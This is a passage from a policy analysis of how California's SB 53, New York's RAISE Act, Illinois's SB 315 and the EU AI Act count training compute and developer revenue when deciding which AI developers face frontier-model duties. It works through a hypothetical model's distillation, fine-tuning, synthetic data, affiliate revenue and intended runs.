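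Once an update takes model C over the state threshold, its developer becomes a frontier developer. In California, it must then publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the new version. That version may be almost identical to the previous month's, which needed no report. For later versions, SB 53 requires a new report only if the developer has "substantially modified" the model.

The Legislature left "substantially" undefined as well. A large frontier developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, and Nelson Mullins advises companies to define the term in their internal policies. So a developer could add an update's compute to the total because the update was material, but publish no new report because the update was not substantial.

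No California agency can settle these meanings by regulation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. Lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology to the Legislature, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A binding definition of "material" would have to come from a court or an amendment.

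### When several runs make one model

SB 53 counts the compute from training applied to "a preceding foundation model", which suggests that if a run started from weights produced by an earlier run, the compute of both counts toward the resulting model.

Suppose model C's developer stops training after 7.2 × 10^25 operations, releases the model, and a year later trains the same weights on new text with another 5 × 10^25. It calls the result model C2 and announces that training took 5 × 10^25 operations. That figure is correct for the second run, but C2 started from model C's weights, so its cumulative total is 1.22 × 10^26 despite the new name.

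Whether earlier compute counts is harder to determine when the developer reuses only part of the earlier work. In model expansion, the developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training the larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute, and they considered it unclear whether the 2023 order counted both stages. Under SB 53, an expanded model seems to be a modification of a preceding foundation model, so the earlier compute should count. A developer that kept a few of the old layers and replaced the rest could more plausibly claim to have trained a new model.

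A developer may copy a base model several times, train each copy for a different specialty, and then combine the copies. Suppose it makes three copies of model C after the first run and spends 10^25 operations on each, training one for mathematics, one for programming and one for translation. Each copy's total, including the first run, is 8.2 × 10^25 operations. The total for the combined product depends on how the developer combines the copies and whose rules it follows.

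| How the developer combines the three specialists | Total under the approach of Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Averages their weights into one model | 1.02 × 10^26 |
| Uses them as experts in a mixture-of-experts model | 8.2 × 10^25, before any further training |
| Keeps them separate and sends each question to the most suitable one | 8.2 × 10^25 for each; no combined total |

When a developer averages the weights of several models, Erben and colleagues count the shared base once and add the compute spent on each branch. Adding the three full totals would count the first run three times and give 2.46 × 10^26. For a mixture-of-experts model built from existing models, they propose using the largest single total instead of the sum, because they expect the combination to draw on existing abilities more than it creates new ones. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way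 and suggest that regulators go back to using the sum if developers exploit the rule.

SB 53 supports a stricter count. Whether the developer averaged the three branches or used them as experts, the fine-tuning of all three went into the final weights, so 1.02 × 10^26 is the more natural total. Specialists that stay separate might also count together, because the law defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Three specialists with a program that chooses among them arguably fit that description. However, the law also requires a foundation model to have been "trained on a broad data set", which suggests a single trained object rather than a product assembled from several.

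**Abandoned runs and small experiments.** Developers test designs on small models before a large run, and they sometimes abandon large runs. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used in both cases because it contributes to the developer's general knowledge, not to the final weights. SB 53 is consistent with this approach because its threshold depends on the computation used to train the model in question. But a developer may become a frontier developer by starting a run planned to exceed 10^26 operations, even if it later abandons that run.

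A run can also include training that is later discarded. If training goes wrong, the developer may return to weights saved several days earlier and continue from there. Suppose model C's developer lost six of the run's 83 days this way. In those six days the chips performed about 5 × 10^24 operations that did not contribute to the final weights. The architecture formula excludes these operations if the developer counts only the tokens used to produce the final weights, but the hardware formula includes them if it uses all 83 days. The approach of Erben and colleagues would exclude them, although they took place during what SB 53 calls "the original training run".

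All of these distinctions depend on records of where each run's starting weights came from. A list of runs with their chip-hours would not show whether two runs produced separate models or one model in two stages.

### Models that another company trained first

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. Suppose model C's developer publishes the weights after the first run, at 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and a second company trains them for another 4 × 10^25 operations. The resulting model took 1.12 × 10^26 operations to make, but neither company performed that many.

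SB 53's definition of a frontier model refers to computing for "the original training run" without specifying who carried it out, so the modified model may well be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is defined by how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". The first company used 7.2 × 10^25 operations and the second used 4 × 10^25, so neither reaches the threshold alone. On this reading, the modified model is a frontier model but has no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report for it. The New York State Senate text has the same wording.

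The rule could also be read as counting only one developer's compute towards a model's total, because it refers to modifications "the developer applies". The second company's model would then be at 4 × 10^25 and would not be a frontier model. Both readings give the same result for a company with no other large models. But if the second company is already a frontier developer because of another model, it would have to publish a transparency report for the modified model only under the first reading.

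Illinois's SB 315 may cover more developers. The version that passed the state Senate covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition, without requiring that the person used all of that computing power. The second company could therefore be a frontier developer under the bill. Read literally, the bill could also cover a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open model that was already above 10^26 operations.

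Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, a model version modified by an unaffiliated person would not make the original trainer a frontier developer. The person who modified it would be a frontier developer if they met the definition for their own version. The amendment left open whether the original trainer's compute counted towards the modifier's total. The version of the bill that passed the Senate does not contain the wording on modified versions.

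Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For model C, a third is 2.4 × 10^25, so the second company's 4 × 10^25 would make it a provider.

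If a modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. For model C, this substitute figure is a seventh of the figure based on its actual compute. A company that added 5 × 10^24 operations would therefore fall below the cutoff if it knew model C's compute and above it if it did not. This gives modifiers a reason to find out the original model's compute, and a developer that keeps it secret can leave companies that modify its model with duties they would otherwise avoid.

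Most modifications use far less than a third of the original model's training compute. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 405B on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train. Erben and colleagues calculate that one stage of the institute's work, which trained the model to favor better answers, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, or one 80,000th as many.

The Commission worded the one-third test for a single modification, so it is uncertain whether it would add up the compute from a series of modifications. Suppose the second company trains model C in two rounds of 2 × 10^25 operations each. Each round uses 28% of the original compute, and the two together use 56%. If the modified model becomes the baseline for the second round, the company could use up to 3.1 × 10^25 operations in that round without exceeding a third. Adding up the rounds, as Pistillo and Villalobos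 proposed for fine-tuning under the 2023 order, would prevent a company from avoiding the test by splitting its training. If a third company carried out the second round, the Commission would also have to add together the work of unrelated companies.

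## Distillation, synthetic data and other models' compute

Model C's total so far includes only operations run on model C itself. But developers also train models on other models' outputs. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher" model's outputs. Synthetic data is a broader term for any training data that a model produced. Producing this material takes compute that isn't used to run or update the student, so the student's total depends on whether the law counts it.

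### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model's prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each token that could come next. In ordinary training, the computer compares this list with the token that actually follows in the text. In the first kind of distillation, the developer also runs the text through the teacher. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The computer measures how far the student's list is from the teacher's and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference.

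In the second kind, the teacher writes text, such as answers to questions or worked solutions to problems, and the developer trains the student on it as if people had written it. The developer doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, so this works even with a model that the developer can use only through another company's paid service.

The student uses the same 6 operations per active parameter per token as in ordinary training, but it learns more from each token. A web page shows only the word its author chose at each position, while the teacher's list shows how plausible every alternative was. Written outputs also help, because a teacher can produce thousands of step-by-step solutions of a kind that people rarely publish, and the developer can discard the bad ones.

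The savings can be large. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos plot data from the *MiniLLM* experiments, in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones using 60% less compute. Based on other examples, they adopt a tenfold saving as a rough upper limit, although they also cite MiniMA, which was distilled from Llama 2 7B using 50 times less compute. All of these models are very small by current standards, so the figures may not hold near 10^26 operations. But large developers do use distillation. Meta, for example, distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

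### Model C's teacher

After reinforcement learning, model C's total was 9.2 × 10^25 operations. Suppose that a teacher with one trillion active parameters wrote 10 trillion of the 60 trillion tokens in model C's first training run. The total already includes model C's own training on those tokens. To write them, the teacher needed one forward pass per token, at 2 operations per active parameter:

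2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 operations

Adding this brings model C to 1.12 × 10^26, above the state threshold. If the teacher's developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens, the architecture formula gives 3 × 10^26 operations for that training, and including them would bring model C's total to about 4.1 × 10^26. Model C has the same weights and abilities in each case, so whether it is above the threshold depends only on the accounting rule.

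The compute per token is the same if the teacher supplies probabilities, since it has to process each token in a forward pass. But a developer using this method may run the teacher over the whole training text. Processing all 60 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold even without model C's own training. The teacher's forward pass takes more compute than the student's forward and backward passes together whenever the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student.

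The consequences also depend on who trained the teacher. If model C's developer trained it, the teacher already makes that company a frontier developer under the state laws, and the only open question is whether model C is also a frontier model. If another company trained the teacher, the accounting rule may determine whether model C's developer has any duties.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student model below the threshold. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model, so neither model would need one if the teacher's compute didn't count towards the student's total. A large frontier developer would still have to address its internal use of the teacher in its safety framework.

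### The state laws and New York's deleted clause

California's Legislature did not mention distillation or synthetic data in SB 53's definition of a frontier model. The definition includes computing "for the original training run", and a regulator could argue that this covers the computing the teacher used to generate text for that run. The word "include" also suggests that the list of activities is not exhaustive. Model C's developer could reply that preparing data is not training, and that the teacher finished generating the text before the run began. Both readings are plausible, but model C exceeds the threshold only under the regulator's.

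Counting the compute used to train the teacher would be much harder. SB 53 adds earlier compute when a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model", but a student model normally starts from fresh weights rather than the teacher's.

The bill that New York's lawmakers originally passed in June 2025, published by the State Senate, also covered a model made "by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. An earlier print from the State Senate defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

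At $3.60 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million buys about 2 × 10^24 operations on the imaginary chip from earlier examples, a fiftieth of the compute threshold. Model C's first run took 50 million chip-hours and would have cost $180 million. Under the clause, model C could therefore have counted as a frontier model even without the teacher's compute added to its total. A regulator would have needed to know that the teacher was a frontier model, that model C had similar capabilities, and that its compute cost more than $5 million.

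The clause had gaps. The teacher itself had to exceed 10^26 operations and $100 million, so a model distilled from another distilled model could fall outside the definition. A developer could argue that its student was noticeably weaker than the teacher and so lacked "similar or equivalent capabilities". The definition was also limited to supervised learning, so it might not have covered reinforcement learning in which the teacher only scored the student's attempts.

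The policy analyst Gluck noted in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the RAISE Act's distillation clause extended coverage to smaller models derived from large ones, while the bill's cost test narrowed the range of developers covered. The clause was still in the act when the governor signed it in December 2025, according to a law-firm alert republished on JD Supra. Cooley reports that the March 2026 amendment removed it.

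The deletion helps developers in New York, since a court could infer that lawmakers no longer wanted a teacher model's size to bring its student models under the law. It matters less for whether the compute used to generate the teacher's text counts toward the student's training compute, because the deleted clause covered some students regardless of their total compute and did not address how to calculate that total.

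### Counting the teacher's output but not its training

The EU has more detailed rules. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards cumulative compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should count the forward passes that generated its synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. It does not have to include the training compute of a teacher model used for distillation. Counted this way, model C's total is 1.12 × 10^26.

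The provider must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data that it then discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts because the provider needed them all to select the 10. If model C's teacher had generated 40 trillion tokens and the developer had kept the best 10 trillion, generating the 40 trillion would have added 8 × 10^25 operations and brought the total to 1.72 × 10^26.

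Model C is far above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP with or without the compute its teacher model used to generate text. A model with a tenth of Model C's compute at every stage would total 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP without that teacher compute and 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP with it.

The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because providers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. The exclusion has no exception for data that the provider published itself. Read literally, it would let model C's developer remove 2 × 10^25 operations from the total by publishing the 10 trillion tokens before training. Competitors could then use the data too, which would discourage many developers from doing this.

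Erben and colleagues would instead count a teacher's forward passes when it supplies probabilities for distillation, because they regard these as tied to a particular training process. They would exclude the generation of reusable text, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with recital 111. A teacher that processed 10 trillion tokens would add 2 × 10^25 operations to model C's total if it supplied probabilities, but none if it generated text. The distinction is weaker than it looks because a developer can also reuse probabilities, by storing them for a fixed text and training a second student on them.

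They also exclude the compute used to train the teacher if its weights stay fixed while the student learns. They would count the training compute of both models if the two train together and each improves the other. A developer could not then exclude one model's compute by presenting it as a finished teacher.

### Counting everything the developer spends

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a much broader rule that counts all the technical compute a developer uses to create a model, including training a teacher, preparing data and training rejected versions. They argue that under any narrower rule, developers would move work into whichever activities were exempt.

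DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. The company had improved V3 by distilling from another of its models, R1, but the figure did not include the cost of training R1. However, a broad rule that added R1's full compute to V3's would count some compute twice. DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's base weights, so R1's total already includes V3's first training stage.

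Casper and colleagues exempt the compute used to make open models and datasets that a developer obtains free from others, partly because records of that compute are often missing. The exemption does not cover the compute used to run these models. If model C's teacher were a free open model, its training would not count, but running it to write 10 trillion tokens would, for a total of 1.12 × 10^26. If model C's developer had trained the teacher for the project, the total would be at least 4.1 × 10^26.

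To stop a developer from releasing its own teacher model just to exempt that model's compute, they suggest that regulators count resources the developer released recently, for instance in the six months before work on the new model began. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so moving the teacher to a partner would not remove its compute from the total. The Commission has no similar exception for a provider's own public data.

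They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, to avoid discouraging developers from doing it. Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety training because it can also increase a model's capabilities and is hard to separate from other training.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two approaches that don't require adding the teacher's compute. A regulator could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. Model C would be covered either way, since its teacher is at 3 × 10^26 and its own total is more than nine times the reduced threshold. But tenfold is a rough figure, and the savings they report vary widely. The 60% saving in the *MiniLLM* data would justify dividing the threshold by 2.5.

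| Rule | How it treats the teacher | Result for model C |
|---|---|---|
| **State laws, narrow reading** | Counts none of its compute | 9.2 × 10^25, below 10^26 |
| **State laws, broad reading** | Counts its writing | 1.12 × 10^26, above 10^26 |
| **New York's 2025 bill** | Covers a similarly capable student of a frontier model if its compute cost exceeds $5 million | Covered, if its capabilities are similar |
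| **European Commission** | Counts its writing, unless the text is public | 1.12 × 10^26 |
| **Erben and colleagues** | Counts supplying probabilities, but not writing reusable text | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| **Casper and colleagues** | Counts its writing, and its training if the developer trained it for the project | At least 4.1 × 10^26 with the developer's own teacher |
| **Pistillo and Villalobos** | Covers the student of a covered teacher, or lowers the threshold tenfold | Covered |

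### Reward models and data filters

A reward model scores another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The earlier calculation for model C left out the compute used for scoring, which is reasonable if a simple program checks the answers. If a reward model of model C's size had processed all 12.5 trillion tokens of rollouts, it would have used another 0.5 × 10^25 operations, and training the reward model would have taken further compute.

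The European Commission excludes compute used to train reward models. It does not say whether running them counts, but its general rule is that providers should include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which favours counting it. If a reward model's weights stay fixed, Erben and colleagues would also count running it but not training it. They argue that nobody can reliably work out how much of the compute spent on such a model improves the model it helps to train.

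Epoch AI considers the exclusion of reward models a serious gap, because the quality of their scores determines what a model can learn through reinforcement learning. It notes that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This suggests reward models matter, but it does not show how much compute they took or how a regulator should divide that compute among the models they helped to train.

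Developers also use models to select training data. Suppose model C's developer started with 300 trillion tokens of raw text and used a model to choose which parts to keep. A filter with one billion parameters would use 6 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of model C's total. One with 20 billion parameters would use 1.2 × 10^25, enough to raise model C's total from 9.2 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26 even without counting any compute from a teacher model.

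Casper and colleagues would count filtering as part of data preparation. Erben and colleagues would not count the compute for producing standard datasets, since a developer can reuse them for other models. The Commission's guidelines do not list filtering, though their general rule might cover it. The state laws do not mention filtering.

The category of synthetic data is also expanding. Kimi K2's developer used other models to create entire practice environments for it, with tools, tasks and scoring criteria. According to Epoch AI, existing rules for counting compute do not neatly cover this work. Generating synthetic data can also take substantial compute. For phi-4, a model known for its heavy use of synthetic data, it took about 25% as much compute as the first stage of training. The 28% figure in the model C example is therefore plausible but on the high side.

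### Data from another company's model

The arithmetic for model C assumed that its developer knew the teacher's size. A developer that pays to use another company's model through an online service knows how many tokens it received and what it paid, but usually not how many active parameters the model has. It can't measure the compute from hardware records either, because the other company owns or rents the chips.

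Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate this compute from the market price. Suppose the service charged $10 per million tokens, or $100 million for 10 trillion. At $3.60 per chip-hour, $100 million would pay for about 28 million chip-hours, which is 10^26 operations at the chips' peak speed. If the chips ran at 20% of peak and the service made no profit, generating the text took 2 × 10^25 operations, which brings model C's total to 1.12 × 10^26. If they ran at 10% of peak and half the price was profit, generating it took 5 × 10^24 operations, and the total is 9.7 × 10^25. The developer cannot check either set of assumptions, and the choice between them determines whether the model is above the threshold.

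The cost, by contrast, appears on an invoice. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend separate cost and compute thresholds, with the law covering any model that exceeds either. New York's original definition required an ordinary frontier model to exceed both, so the law did not cover a model below the compute threshold, however much it cost. A cost threshold would also cover developers who rely on human-written data, which can be expensive but takes no training compute to produce.

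A developer that buys a finished dataset may know even less, because the seller might have used a model to write some of it without disclosing this. Erben and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic data or which model produced it. A rule that counted the compute used to generate this data would need sellers to keep and share records, or it would hold developers responsible for a figure they couldn't calculate.

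State law's definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that a person has used or intends to use. If another company ran the teacher, it is unclear whether a developer that buys the teacher's text has used the computing power that produced it. Model C could therefore be a frontier model on a broad reading, while its developer could argue that it had used only 9.2 × 10^25 operations itself.

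### Objections to counting the teacher's training

Adding a teacher's full training compute to each student's total would count the same compute many times. If the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and had 20 students, the students' totals would together include 6 × 10^27 operations for a single training run. The totals would also be poor guides to capability, because a small student does not become as capable as a model trained from scratch with 3 × 10^26 operations.

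Counting the teacher's training compute would also affect small companies. A start-up might train a model with 10^22 operations, using a few thousand answers from the teacher. Including the teacher's training would bring the model's total to just over 3 × 10^26, and the start-up could face a frontier developer's duties if the law treated it as having used that compute. Covering every student of a covered teacher, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, would have the same effect unless the rule set a minimum size.

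New York's 2025 bill had such a minimum. A student model counted as a frontier model only if its compute cost more than $5 million, and its developer counted as a large developer only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on its only distilled model would not have been covered, even if that model was unusually capable.

Another option is to divide the teacher's training compute among its students. If the teacher generated 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime and 10 trillion went to model C, model C would receive a tenth of the teacher's 3 × 10^26 operations. Its total would then be 1.42 × 10^26, including the compute used to generate the text. This avoids counting the same compute 20 times, but the share changes with later use. If the teacher's lifetime output grew to 1,000 trillion tokens, model C's share would fall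 to 1% and its total to 1.15 × 10^26, although nothing about model C had changed. The developer of a popular commercial model could also assign most of its training compute to ordinary customers.

Counting only the compute used to generate the teacher's output, as the Commission does, avoids this problem. Each student's total includes the compute for the text it received, so a few thousand answers add almost nothing and 10 trillion tokens add a substantial amount. The drawback is that the rule treats output from an excellent teacher the same as output from a poor one of the same size, even though the teacher's quality is much of the reason developers use distillation.

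Regulators could also stop treating each model separately. Casper and colleagues mention regulating developers or "model families", and Epoch AI suggests regulating whole organisations. If a teacher and its students formed one family, a developer could not avoid duties for a popular student by keeping its teacher private. Casper and colleagues leave the practical details open, including what would make two models part of the same family. The approach would also help less when the teacher and student belong to unrelated companies, since the student's developer might have no large model of its own.

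### What a model's outputs can show

An investigator who suspects distillation might compare the two models' answers. Shared mistakes or unusual phrases would suggest that the teacher's text had reached the student's training data, as would a student giving the teacher's name as its own. But the student's developer might have collected that text from public web pages without using the teacher. The Commission excludes public synthetic data for a similar reason.

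Exceptional performance is also ambiguous evidence. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating further when a model does unusually well for its reported compute. Distillation would produce that result, but so would better data, a more efficient design or effective reinforcement learning.

Even firm proof of distillation would not establish model C's total compute. At 2 × 10^12 operations per token, the teacher would have to generate 4 trillion tokens to bring model C's total from 9.2 × 10^25 operations to the threshold. Similarities between the two models' answers cannot show whether model C's developer used one trillion tokens or 10 trillion, or how many it discarded. The company that ran the teacher is better placed to know, since it has the teacher's parameter count and may have logs of the tokens it supplied to each customer.

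## Revenue, affiliates and the developer's intentions

Two of the tests in the state laws concern the developer rather than the model. A developer's revenue determines whether it is a large frontier developer, which has heavier duties. In California and New York, its intentions can make it a frontier developer before any of its models has passed 10^26 operations.

All three laws use a revenue test, which counts the "annual gross revenues" that a developer "together with its affiliates" had in "the preceding calendar year". The threshold is $500 million. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's law originally had no revenue test, and Morrison Foerster note that the 2026 amendment added one in place of a definition based on compute. California's law defines "affiliate", but none of the three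 laws defines "gross revenues" or "control".

### Last year's revenue

Revenue is what a company earns from customers before subtracting costs, so a developer that sells $600 million of services is above the threshold even if it loses $2 billion.

Young companies often announce an annualised run rate, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Suppose a developer's monthly revenue rises by $4 million each month, from $16 million in January 2026 to $60 million in December. Its run rate in December is $720 million, but its revenue for the year is $456 million. That is below the $500 million threshold, so it is not a large frontier developer at any point in 2027. If it keeps growing at that pace, it earns $1.03 billion in 2027 and becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. Its revenue over the previous twelve months passes $500 million in January 2027, so the calendar-year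 rule delays the heavier duties by about eleven months. The rule also fixes the developer's status for the whole of 2027, whereas a run-rate test could change it every month.

A company's status as a large developer changes on January 1, before it has closed its December books. None of the three laws gives a newly large developer extra time to publish its safety framework, and the 90 days in the Illinois act apply only to hiring an auditor. A developer that expects to finish the year near $500 million in revenue therefore has to prepare the framework before it knows whether it will need one.

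The accounting method can also matter. If a customer paid the developer $60 million in December 2026 for services during 2027, ordinary accounts would record that revenue in 2027, as the developer delivered the services, while a count of cash received would put it in 2026 and bring that year's total to $516 million. The statutes don't name a method, but companies of this size normally record revenue as they deliver services, and a court would probably start from those accounts.

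Sales through a cloud company raise a harder problem. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a laboratory's models through a cloud provider, which keeps 30% and passes on $420 million. Under US accounting rules, a seller that controls the service before the customer receives it reports the full price. If the laboratory controls the service, its revenue is $600 million and the provider's $180 million is a cost. If the provider buys access and resells it as its own service, the laboratory's revenue is $420 million. Two laboratories with the same customers and the same cash receipts could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because their contracts differ. A regulator might argue that "gross" means $600 million either way, but in the second case the laboratory could fairly reply that the $180 million was never its revenue.

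Investment does not count as revenue, so a laboratory could raise $5 billion from shareholders, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sell almost nothing. It would then be a frontier developer but not a large frontier developer. Even if the interest on its cash counted, $5 billion at 4% would earn only $200 million a year. A charity doing the same work might be classed as large, because US charities record donations as revenue. With $600 million in donations, its revenue would be above the threshold even if it sold no more than the laboratory did. If the laboratory belonged to a university, New York's act would exempt its academic research, but Gluck points out that SB 53 has no such exemption.

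*More on SB 53*, a critical commentary published while the bill was pending, argues that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean start-up trains it. That is a fair objection to a law about catastrophic risk. The commentary also gives practical reasons for exempting small firms: compliance is expensive, and the exemption keeps the law from protecting incumbents. Those reasons apply only weakly to a laboratory with $5 billion in the bank.

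The Legislature instructed the California Department of Technology to recommend updates so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The laboratory with $5 billion fits that description better than it fits the revenue test. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026.

### Whose revenue counts

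An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The test includes all of the affiliates' revenue, even revenue unrelated to AI. If a retail group with $40 billion in sales owns a laboratory that earns $5 million, the laboratory is above the revenue threshold. A laboratory is also above the threshold if its founder controls a separate manufacturer with $3 billion in sales, even though neither company owns shares in the other.

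*More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies, including banks, retailers and hospital systems, had sales above $500 million in 2024. Any of them that trained a frontier model would take on the heavier duties, but the commentary predicts that nearly all will license one instead. It also warns that revenue thresholds favour large buyers that outsource a regulated activity to small, exempt firms. SB 53 may limit this, because if a bank paid an unaffiliated start-up to train a frontier model, a regulator could argue that the bank had "initiated the training" and used the computing power it paid for, which would make the bank a large frontier developer.

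Control is easiest to establish when an investor owns more than half of the voting shares. US securities regulations define an affiliate in nearly the same words as SB 53, and they define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or other means. A court might borrow that definition, under which an investor with 30% of the shares and one board seat would probably not have control. The investor could have control if it could also dismiss the chief executive, or if the laboratory needed its consent for every budget. If the laboratory has $50 million in sales and the investor has $200 billion, the finding on control determines whether the laboratory meets the revenue threshold.

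In a joint venture, two companies might each own half of a laboratory, and neither could direct it alone. If control requires the power to act alone, neither parent is an affiliate and only the laboratory's own revenue counts. If control can be shared, both parents' revenue counts too. The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly list a joint venture among the "persons" that can be developers, so the venture itself can have duties, but this doesn't settle whose revenue to add.

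New York and Illinois also define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". This could matter more for compute than for revenue, because the affiliate clause applies only to revenue. Suppose the two companies that trained model C in turn, each using fewer than 10^26 operations, were subsidiaries of one group. A regulator there could treat them as acting in concert, and therefore as one person. SB 53 does not define "person", so California's Attorney General would have to rely on the act's general instruction that courts interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

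Sales within a group can also inflate the total. If a laboratory earns $350 million, including $100 million from a sister company, and the sister company earns $200 million from outside customers, their revenues add up to $550 million. Consolidated accounts, which present a group as one business, exclude the internal sale and show $450 million. "Collectively had" could mean either figure, though the consolidated one avoids counting the $100 million twice.

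New York's new office, unlike any California agency, may adopt rules that settle some of these points.

### Checking a revenue claim

| Evidence | What it can show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Audited accounts** | Revenue for the year, how the company treats payments to partners, which subsidiaries it consolidates | Private companies seldom publish them; they may cover a different twelve months |
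| **Tax returns** | Income declared to a government, with penalties for lying | Confidential; tax rules on timing and on group membership differ from accounting rules |
| **Securities filings** | Quarterly and yearly revenue, major shareholders, important contracts | Mostly limited to listed companies |
| **Investor documents** | Monthly revenue, forecasts, board seats and veto rights | Confidential and often unaudited; they may quote a run rate |

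Revenue is easier to verify than compute because other parties also hold records of it. The customer has the invoice, both parties' banks have records of the payment, and an auditor can ask the customer to confirm the amount. A company that trains a model in its own data centre, however, may hold the only records of the operations it used. Developers also have a reason unrelated to AI law to report revenue accurately, since investors and lenders can sue over false accounts.

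An outsider can often check a listed company's revenue against the threshold in minutes. If the company's financial year ends in June, adding the four quarters from January to December gives its calendar-year revenue. If its quarters end in January, April, July and October, the outsider can only estimate that total, because the quarters don't match the calendar year. The lack of an exact total rarely matters for a company with $5 billion in sales.

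A private developer near the threshold is much harder to check from outside. Press reports of its run rate don't give its booked revenue, and the contracts that determine whether it records revenue gross or net are confidential. Whether an investor controls the developer may depend on an unpublished shareholders' agreement.

The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois will help only partly. A privately held large frontier developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. But if a company decides that its main investor is not an affiliate, and that the company is therefore not large, it has no duty to file the statement that would reveal the investor's stake. The list also covers only ownership, so a regulator could miss control exercised through a contract.

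Nor does proof of revenue establish coverage by itself, since someone still has to prove the compute.

### Intending to cross the compute threshold

Under SB 53 and New York's act, a developer that has not yet used 10^26 operations on a model counts as a frontier developer only if it has "initiated the training" and "intends to use" that much compute. Buying chips for a future run is not enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the test differently, as covering a person who "plans to train" a frontier model and has access to the necessary compute, which would include a developer that had not started training.

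SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which could be read literally to exclude every unfinished model. But the words about intention would then have no effect, and courts generally avoid such readings.

The objection is stronger in Illinois. An earlier draft from the General Assembly contained "has used, or intends to use", but the enacted version covers someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using the specified computing power. A developer partway through a run could argue that lawmakers deliberately removed intention. A regulator could answer that "initiates" must still have some meaning, and that it most naturally describes a run that has not yet reached its total computing power.

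Suppose a company with no earlier frontier model plans to train one with 200 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. On model C's cluster, the run lasts 139 days and passes 10^26 operations on day 116. Until then, the company is a frontier developer only because it intends to pass that threshold. SB 53 already forbids it to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires it to have a safety framework if its revenue is high enough. From day 116, it is a frontier developer whatever it intended. Misstating its plans would therefore delay these duties by less than four months, and would not delay them at all for a company that already had a frontier model.

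The best evidence of intention is the run plan, because the planned parameters and tokens give the total compute directly. Other documents need more interpretation. Reserving the cluster's 25,000 chips for 140 days would cost about $300 million at $3.60 per chip-hour and provide 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. But if the company used half the chips to serve customers, the training run would get only 6 × 10^25. A budget or board paper that assigns the whole $300 million to one model is stronger evidence than the reservation. Investigators would also need the budget for later stages, since a developer that plans a first run of 7.2 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning of 3 × 10^25 intends from the start to pass the threshold.

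Plans may also be conditional. A developer could approve a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and decide whether to extend it after seeing the results. Until then, it could honestly say that it had no settled intention to pass 10^26. That claim would be hard to believe if it had already reserved chips for the extension and promised investors the larger model. It would matter when the developer decided to extend the run, and the evidence might be an email or the minutes of a meeting.

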